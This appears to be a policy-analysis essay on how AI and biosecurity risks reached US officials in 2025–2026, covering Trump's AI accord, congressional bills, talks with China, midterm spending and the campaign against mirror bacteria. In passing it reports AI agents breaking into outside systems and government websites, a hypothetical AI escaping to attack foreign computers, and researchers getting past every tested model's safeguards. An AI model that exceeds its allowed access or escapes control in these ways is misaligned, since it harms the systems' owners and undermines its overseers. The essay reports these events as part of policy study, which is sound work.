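Amodei now wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. A law would bind the companies that made no promises, including any whose heads do not share his concern. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right,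 the heads of American companies could not slow down for long enough without an agreement between the US and China, even if they were all convinced of the risk and trusted one another.

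## The United States government and AI risk, 2025 to 2026

Only the American government could make an agreement with China, or pass a law requiring every leading company to wait before using a new model to build the next, but in early 2025 it was removing rules on AI. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to officials. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

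By December 2026 Trump had signed a safety accord with six companies, begun talks on AI with China and told an interviewer that he did not mind guardrails, but none of this put a legal duty on the companies.

### From the Paris speech to the summer of 2026

The Trump administration took some dangers seriously in 2025. Its action plan that July told officials to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the administration opposed regulation, especially by the states. Congress was less hostile to state laws. That same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposal to keep states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Trump tried again in December with an order that, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asks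 David Sacks, his AI adviser, to prepare a single federal law to replace them.

The first shift came in June 2026, when Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) tentatively attributes the order to the models' growing ability to hack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, too late to explain the order. The review began in early August, but The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that its terms were unclear and that people in the industry doubted it had much force.

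The table separates attempts to persuade the government from outside events and from what the government said or decided.

| Date in 2026 | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June | Decision | Trump orders a voluntary review of frontier models |
| July | Event | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into outside systems |
| 8–12 September | Persuasion | Coxon resigns with a public warning, and Amodei calls for a slower pace |
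| 14 September | Statement | Trump dismisses guardrails |
| 16 September | Persuasion | Scientists brief members of Congress in private |
| 23 September | Persuasion | Altman and Amodei address the UN Security Council |
| 25 September | Decision | The United States and China announce a dialogue on AI |
| 29 September | Decision | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 4 October | Decision | Trump names Jay Clayton to lead a task force |
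| 3 November | Event | Republicans lose both houses of Congress |
| 8 November | Statement | Trump says he does not mind guardrails |
| Late November | Statement | Treasury secretary reports an unwritten understanding with China on military AI |
| 3 December | Decision | The six companies agree dates for carrying out the accord |

By 14 September Trump knew about the summer's incidents and could have read the warnings from Coxon and Amodei. That day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America already had one. He signed the accord fifteen days later.

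### The briefing of 16 September

Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who wants to ban superintelligence, had invited members of both parties to a closed briefing the following week on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists as speakers Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), Hinton called that attack a "little Chernobyl" and said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act.

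Few of the people who most needed convincing came. Nearly everyone who attended was a Democrat, and John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which cites NBC. The effort failed at the first step of the six-step chain for almost the whole Republican Party, which then controlled the White House and both houses of Congress.

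After the briefing, Kennedy said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior species and endangering humanity, people should take it seriously. This is very close to the prudence about unlikely disasters that Aird hoped to promote, but Kennedy probably did not get it from Hinton. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported his plan for a law on the subject the day before the briefing, so the briefing fails the hoop test as an explanation for his bill.

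Little else about the briefing's effect can be checked. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out that the briefing left no transcript or sworn testimony, and the public knows only what participants told reporters. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, said lawmakers were in the last few minutes in which they could gain meaningful control of AI agents. In the remarks SBS News carries, neither she nor Kennedy says the briefing changed their mind.

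### Bills in Congress

Kennedy brought his bill to the Senate on the day of the briefing. It would have required every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have an emergency off switch, and let the developer decide when to use it. The amendment that ControlAI's supporters proposed in Britain would have given that decision to a minister. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that checks prescriptions. He suggested that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

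Paul objected to the bill's scope and to how little Congress knew. A narrower definition of "advanced" might resolve the first objection without any change in Paul's values. A single senator can block unanimous consent, so the episode does not show how many other senators agreed with Kennedy.

Congress had not yet acted on several other proposals. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran responded to the Hugging Face attack with a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful models and let the government order a shutdown if necessary. Lieu hoped for progress in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senior senators from both parties, including Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce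 Committee, were also discussing a law that would require companies to test for catastrophic dangers and report them. Cruz said it was still unclear whether they could agree, and by mid-September they had published no text. OpenAI was the company most in favour of these talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had the power to delay AI legislation. Anna Paulina Luna, a fellow Republican, had asked for an emergency session to regulate AI. Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in such a session, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred to have lawmakers meet with the heads of AI companies, and said he had suggested this to Trump.

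### The White House accord

Executives from the companies came to the White House on 29 September. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson also attended and promised "steady hands" but no legislation. If the meeting came from his suggestion, it was originally meant as an alternative to a law.

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed a one-page accord with Trump. It calls for each company to have controls that monitor models in training and in use for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons; an internal team to make sure the controls work; an outside auditor; and oversight by a committee of its board. Trump called this self-policing. Crowell & Moring see the accord as a turn away from the June review, since the companies now check themselves. *White House unveils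 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. In Paris nineteen months earlier, he had warned against heavy regulation, so his position had hardly changed.

The accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they had promised to admit outside evaluators 17 days earlier, but it added more for the other four companies. A public promise also has some legal weight, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive their customers, which might include a company that claims to follow the accord while ignoring it. But any of the six could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing.

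The companies and the government took two months to agree on dates. At a meeting on 3 December, each company said it would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to have" the board committee meet by then. The accord sets no penalty for missing these dates. Each company also hires its own auditor, which raises the same concern about independence that evaluators had about Anthropic's choice of Accenture.

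On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal officials to call any kind of AI "super intelligence", which is why the task force he announced on 4 October is named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

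The task force has 120 days to write a report, due in February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its charter raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a requirement would partly replace the reporting rules that Trump abolished on his first day. The charter also calls for an assessment of the harm that excessive regulation could do. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue with the companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the plan lacked authority from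 Congress and might not last.

### The dialogue with China

Washington and Beijing announced their dialogue on 25 September, at the end of a state visit by Xi Jinping. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one keeps the word "AI". The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The agreement is unlikely to have resulted from Altman's and Amodei's speeches at the UN Security Council two days earlier, because governments usually negotiate the results of a state visit well in advance.

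If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing could easily mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning through the channel might prevent retaliation. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks should also help the two countries share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He added that neither side should have any illusions about their differences.

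After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentions this, so the public has only Bessent's account of the agreement.

Some of this existed before 2025. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House put in writing. Trump's understanding covers more kinds of decision but has less backing. Unlike under the INF Treaty, neither government has given anything up, and inspectors have nothing to check yet. Even so, Trump has kept talking to China, his main rival, about the danger despite opposing what he calls "globalist regulation", and an agreement to slow AI development would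 need such talks first.

### Money and voters in the midterm elections

Two groups with money from the AI industry tried to influence the elections for the next Congress. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic and Amodei. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

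| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules | Lighter rules |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners among them | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The win rates are a poor measure of which side persuaded more voters, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In the general election, its network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The two groups opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost that primary after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and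 Leading the Future contributed $8 million to the campaign against him.

Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Since January 2026, Wiener's law has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, while Congress has only discussed imposing such duties. Electing candidates like these changes what those in power care about without persuading anyone already in office. Election campaigns can also frighten sitting lawmakers. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers into silence on AI safety.

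In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But Chow (2026) connects the results mainly to anger about data centres in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and people can oppose a data centre because of its effect on their electricity bills without having thought about extinction. As Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) acknowledge in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, the Democrats also had a strong national swing behind them, so some of their candidates would have won without mentioning AI.

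### What Trump believes about the danger

Trump gave his fullest account of his views to Ross Douthat of CBS's *60 Minutes*, in an interview broadcast on 8 November. Douthat reminded him that some of the people building AI put the chance of it destroying humanity at 10 per cent. Trump answered that the risk was "not nearly as real" as they made out and that the Justice Department could manage it. He said officials had told the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail", but would not say who. Prosecutors mostly act after somebody has broken a law, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

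Trump can reasonably doubt the 10 per cent figure, but that doubt alone does not justify rejecting costly precautions. Even if the true chance were 0.1 per cent, removing it would be worth $3.3 trillion to Americans by the cost-benefit test described earlier. He would also have to believe that the precautions would barely lower the risk, or that they would create another danger of similar size.

Trump told Douthat that China was a year behind and that if America did not have the technology, China would, which would put the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). He also said, wrongly, that China had no guardrails. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, though those rules deal more with political content than with catastrophe. An adviser could correct him without changing his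 values, and the correction might matter because his stated objection to strict rules is that they would leave America in "a deep second position".

### Why his position moved

The rivalry with China helps to explain why Trump avoids binding rules, but not why he acted in September, since the rivalry was already there. The events of that month fit the timing better. Between the post on 14 September and the accord on 29 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused work on its most capable models. The heads of three leading companies had also just endorsed a slower pace, which made it harder to dismiss the warnings as complaints from outsiders. The accord let Trump respond quickly, without going through Congress or restricting anyone.

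The accord's form suits the industry's interests, because voluntary promises burden companies less than a law would. Technology donors had also given enormous sums to Trump's party, and Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections. But the industry was not united. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, so Trump was offering it less regulation than it had publicly requested, though it may have expected those rules to be mild or to replace stricter state laws. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future's network that month.

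Public opinion probably explains most of the change in tone in November. Trump spoke to Douthat after his party had lost both houses, and said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety. He now needs their support to pass any law. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) describes this as a sign of some openness, though how much is unclear. He cannot run again, but he may still care about his party and about how much a hostile Congress investigates him. Voters were pushing for safeguards, so public opinion does not justify having none.

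There is little sign of a change in values. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to be careful". He could have said this without caring any more about the victims of a disaster than he did in 2025. He may have come to believe that AI is somewhat more dangerous than he thought, but in the passages Freedom Bunker quotes, he doesn't credit any scientist, official or incident with changing his mind. The June review is the best evidence that new information reached his government, because it came before the incidents, the public alarm and most of the campaigning.

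Trump's response to a bill would be better evidence of his position than another interview. The new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in charge of the committees that call witnesses and write laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to win over Republicans such as Kennedy and then get Trump's signature.

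## What persuasion adds to AI safety and biosecurity work

If Congress writes an AI law in 2027, it will rely on tests, standards and advice from people who mostly do not see themselves as campaigners. Malde guessed that AI safety and biosecurity work already includes some spreading of values to people in power. People in these fields spend a lot of time persuading officials, but they seldom try to change what officials care about.

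### How existing work reaches officials

Technical research is the least direct way to influence people in power. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, works on germ-killing ultraviolet light and glycol vapours, which could stop diseases from spreading through indoor air. Intercept, a new fund that aims to end respiratory infections, has $500 million, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity organisations report their activities. If such equipment works and becomes cheap, a health minister can protect hospitals without taking much money from anything else, which changes her incentives even if no researcher ever speaks to her.

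Testing AI models mainly changes beliefs. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of Sunak's £100 million taskforce, reported that its researchers had found ways round the safeguards of every model they tested, though some took much longer than others. A minister who had assumed the companies' safeguards were secure would learn that researchers could get past them.

Advisers also concentrate on facts, sometimes as a matter of policy. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. The experts deliberately make no policy recommendations. The UN Secretary-General advises his Scientific Advisory Board on which subjects to cover. The board's March 2026 brief on AI deception explains how a system that misleads people about what it knows or intends differs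 from one that makes ordinary mistakes.

Work on standards and laws mostly changes incentives. In 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organise an open letter asking Congress to make DNA sellers screen their orders and keep records. Altman, Amodei and some companies that sell synthetic DNA signed it. Legislators who had feared a fight with industry could see that some of it wanted the rule. A seller that already screens orders would also gain from the rule, because its competitors could no longer save money by skipping the checks. Sentinel Bio, a charitable fund, supports two organisations that are writing a standard for checking customers, but does not say how much it gives them.

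Advocates such as ControlAI, which has 9 to 15 staff, also work on politicians' beliefs and incentives by showing them what scientists fear and what voters want. Public First spent far more, over $63 million, but mostly on changing who holds office.

Some organisations place experts inside government. In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service pays specialists in AI and biosecurity to work temporarily in congressional offices and federal agencies. The European Commission has appointed Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to its panel of independent experts on the EU's AI Act. Experts on the staff do not have to ask for a meeting, and they can help while officials are still drafting a measure. But an office that takes in an expert probably wants the advice already, so counting placements does not show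 how many officials changed their minds.

### The warning about mirror life

Scientists have recently persuaded several governments to pay attention to the threat from mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect them. Mirror bacteria would find less food, but they could use some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh quotes the synthetic biologist Sebastian Oehm, who argues that even slow growth would be exponential if the bacteria multiplied faster than they died.

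Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes how concern about mirror bacteria spread. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended mirror bacteria as an exciting idea to fund to the US National Science Foundation, which gave about $4 million to a team that included the biologist Kate Adamala. The same year Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with close ties to effective altruism, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror bacteria.

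Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt explained his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could reassure him. A growing group then spent months trying to disprove the hypothesis. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report.

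These scientists changed their minds about facts. Adamala and John Glass already cared about the survival of life on Earth. Adamala told Zadeh that her change was "very gradual". Glass, who had worked on synthetic cells for much of the past 20 years, felt ill as he went through the arguments and counterarguments.

Values probably mattered at an earlier stage. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in the 1990s, but nobody examined it seriously for decades. Open Philanthropy paid for the work because it was looking for unlikely catastrophes. This fits Shulman and Thornley's view that longtermist values can motivate campaigners even if officials never adopt them.

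Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. People who could act alone responded fastest. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as the group knew in 2025, everyone who had been trying to create mirror bacteria had stopped. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charitable funders said they would not pay for such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. In 2026 the British government promised to work on the risk, and an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation said in a joint statement that such organisms "should never be created".

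The American ban on funding dangerous pathogen research also covers mirror organisms, but the U.S. Government mentions them only in a footnote. The scientists probably deserve credit for the footnote, since few officials would otherwise have thought of mirror organisms, but not for the ban, which had older causes. Relman had briefed Biden's White House, so either the message carried over from Biden's administration to Trump's or it reached Trump's officials by another route.

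Other responses were weaker. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that somebody might misuse. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* on 31 July that governments had not yet articulated policy responses. The new American policy is dated 20 July, so Parker and colleagues may have finished writing before it came out, or they may have missed the footnote. In November, Glickstein (2026) was still explaining to officials, in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, what mirror life is and how somebody might make it.

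Mirror life is also an unusually easy case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons already existed when experts warned about them, and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and they seem to offer little benefit. Forgoing them is closer to Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons than to anything campaigners ask of AI companies, which would lose a great deal of money by slowing down.

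### A willing minister and a workable measure

A minister who accepts that mirror life is dangerous still has to decide which experiments to stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes Glass's remark that almost everyone agrees it should not be created, but finds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Adamala would not allow mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly simple. Ting Zhu, a Chinese molecular biologist who has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome, replies that it would not be alive and could help make useful drugs. Banning mirror ribosomes could needlessly deprive patients of medicines, but allowing them could mean that only the last and easiest step is banned.

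Persuasion has therefore created a need for technical work. The Carnegie Endowment has set up a group to recommend where governments could set limits. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on the steps that would lead to a mirror bacterium.

Somebody also has to enforce the limits. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth" and that research funders and journals have the most power over scientists' careers. She recalled that many papers appeared as soon as the NIH lifted its pause on risky virus research in 2017, as if some work had quietly continued.

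DNA screening has the opposite problem. Sellers already know how to screen orders, but Congress has not required them to. A legislator who became convinced could support the open letter's proposal without having to devise anything new.

A simple formula shows how the two kinds of work depend on each other. If w is the chance that an official is willing to act and m is the chance that a workable measure is ready for her, then

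chance of a useful decision = w × m

Suppose willingness (w) is 20 per cent and readiness (m) is 10 per cent, so the chance of a useful decision is their product, 2 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to willingness would raise that chance to 3 per cent, while adding ten to readiness would raise it to 4 per cent. If a point of each takes about the same effort to gain, extra effort achieves more on whichever is lower.

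In practice, w and m also affect each other. Ministers are more willing to adopt a measure that is cheap and tested, and once willing, they can fund tests. Bush was able to follow his interest in pandemics with a budget request within months, partly because his health department already had a draft plan. Senator Kennedy was willing to require off switches for AI, but Paul blocked the bill, partly because he thought it was too broad.

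A government that is willing to act may also choose a poor measure. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that new US limits on pathogen research could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. If they are right, years of warnings about risky research helped produce a rule that reduces one danger but increases another.

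### What a campaign might be worth

Every input in the following calculation is an assumption. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe within 20 years, a law would cut that risk by a tenth, and a campaign raises the chance of the law by 2 percentage points. Then

fall in risk = 0.02 × 0.1 × 5% = 0.01 percentage points

This is a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. The 2 points cover the first five steps of the chain. For example, the campaign might have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the right minister and then a 30 per cent chance of changing her mind. She might have a 30 per cent chance of having enough influence to get the law passed, a 50 per cent chance of using that influence, and a 90 per cent chance of staying convinced for long enough. Multiplied together, these give about 2 per cent. If the law already had an independent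 40 per cent chance of passing for other reasons, the campaign would add only 1.2 points.

A campaign can also backfire. Suppose it has a probability b of provoking a reaction that raises the risk by a fraction g, perhaps because politicians who resent the campaign repeal an existing safeguard. With p for the gain in the chance of the law, f for the fraction of the risk that the law removes and R for the original risk, the result is

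net fall in risk = R × (p × f − b × g)

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. For backfiring, g is a tenth.

| Input | Original value | Low value | Net fall in risk | High value | Net fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the chance of the law | 2 points | 0.1 points | 0.0005 points | 10 points | 0.05 points |
| Share of the risk the law removes | 10% | 1% | 0.001 points | 30% | 0.03 points |
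| Risk of catastrophe | 5% | 1% | 0.002 points | 15% | 0.03 points |
| Chance of backfiring | 0% | 0% | 0.01 points | 5% | −0.015 points |

The size of the result, which varies a hundredfold between the low and high values, depends most on how much the campaign changes the chance that the law passes. The ranges are guesses, and the one for this effect is especially hard to narrow. Lobbying had no detectable effect on American legislators in Camp and colleagues' experiments, and ControlAI's signatures do not show whether any law became more likely. The original risk matters less than it seems to, because a higher risk raises the value of technical work against the same threat in the same proportion.

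The chance of backfiring is the only input that can turn the benefit into harm. At 2 per cent, the expected harm cancels the whole benefit, and nobody knows whether the chance for real campaigns is higher or lower than that.

To match a fall of 0.01 points, technical work with the same budget would have to remove a five-hundredth of the risk on average. A project with a 1 per cent chance of removing a fifth of the risk would do that. If officials had only an even chance of adopting a successful result, the result would have to remove two-fifths of the risk.

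If the campaign costs $2 million, Intercept's $500 million fund would have to halve the risk, cutting it by 2.5 points, to do as much good per dollar. That would be hard for any fund, so on these figures persuasion looks like much better value. But if the campaign raises the chance of the law by only 0.1 points, the fund has to remove only a fortieth of the risk to match it. The calculation leaves out the ordinary influenza that the fund might also prevent, which could be a great deal. It also leaves out what taxpayers or companies would have to pay to meet the law's requirements, which makes the campaign look cheaper than it is.

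### Losing one party or the public's trust

Politicians may reject a warning because of who else supports it. Almost everyone at Sanders's briefing on AI was a Democrat. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it.

An experiment on trust in a scientific journal suggests that an adviser who openly backs one party may lose the other party's trust and gain very little. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told a random selection of Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted the journal less and were less likely to ask for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines. The endorsement hardly changed what people thought of either candidate.

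Campaigners can reduce this risk by choosing messengers whom both parties trust. Dean Ball, who helped organise the letter on DNA screening, had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. GCBR Organization Updates reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the worried scientists helped to found, has planned a meeting with the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Reducing the risk is harder for groups that fund election campaigns, because they have to oppose some candidates.

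Warnings can also reduce trust in experts. Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that biosecurity was starting to resemble "the boy who cried wolf". Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects ordinary organisms to outcompete mirror bacteria and ranks the threat about number 382 on his list. If governments prevent mirror life, nobody will find out whether he was right, so a successful warning will be hard to tell from a false alarm.

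Officials may also mistake one funder's view for a consensus. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate on mirror biology, raises the question of "who funds the alarm". Coefficient Giving has given more than $400 million to work on AI and biosecurity, according to Zadeh, and helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund requested the National Academies workshop and provides the secretariat for the Carnegie group. A minister who hears from the fund, the workshop and the Carnegie group might think she has heard several independent opinions.

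There are good replies to this worry. The Sloan Foundation also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and RAND, a research organisation, published Glickstein's guide using its own funds. Some of the scientists argued against their own interests. Adamala, for example, had a grant to work towards mirror cells. Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh, was not worried when he first heard of the danger and changed his mind only after studying how immune cells detect invaders. Organisations could make such replies more convincing by telling officials at the first meeting who funds them.

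### Drawing attention to weapons

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the American invasion. Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. In January 1999 Clinton had spoken publicly about the danger, though Zawahiri did not say whose warnings he meant.

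Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report warning that somebody might try to make mirror bacteria too, believing they would be a controllable weapon. RAND still advises against secrecy because the materials and skills are available around the world, and because openness makes it easier for rivals such as the United States and China to trust each other.

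The scientists also had little choice but to speak publicly, because the idea of mirror life was already in print and well-meaning researchers were trying to create it. So far the scientists have attracted less attention than they expected. In October 2025, most of the audience at a panel on mirror life in Paris had barely heard of it, even though they were attending a synthetic biology competition.

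The amount of detail is harder to justify. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, has said that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. Other scientists need technical detail to check a warning, but a minister does not. Advisers can tell her that a dangerous method exists without describing it, and let a few experts with security clearance check the details. With AI, ambition has been a bigger problem than malice, because early warnings helped interest some founders of the leading companies in the field.

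### Manipulation

Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by bypassing a person's judgment, for example by hiding who is paying or exaggerating a danger. One test is whether the method would still work if an official knew exactly how the persuader was using it. Showing her a test result would still work, but a dinner with a lobbyist, which raised legislators' support in Grose and colleagues' trial, might not.

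Experts placed in officials' offices are a harder case, because somebody else may pay them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress. Critics feared that one donor's focus on extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. A fellow can fairly reply that the donor does not direct her work and that Congress has few technical experts. But a programme that selects people for their interest in catastrophic risk will affect what their offices hear about, even if every fellow gives honest advice, though an office that knows this can seek other opinions.

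Values spreading is easier to accuse of manipulation than ordinary briefing, because an official can have a second expert check whether a safeguard works, but not whether she ought to care more about people who are not yet born. Arguments and thought experiments that help her decide for herself are easier to defend than repeated emotional appeals. Tomasik and Baumann draw a similar distinction.

Parker and colleagues recommend that governments be open about mirror life, use analogies carefully, answer likely objections and adapt their messages to each audience. Adapting a message is harmless if only the emphasis changes. An adviser can talk to a defence minister about weapons and to an agriculture minister about crops. But if she tells one that mirror bacteria are ten years away and the other thirty, they may find out and stop believing her.
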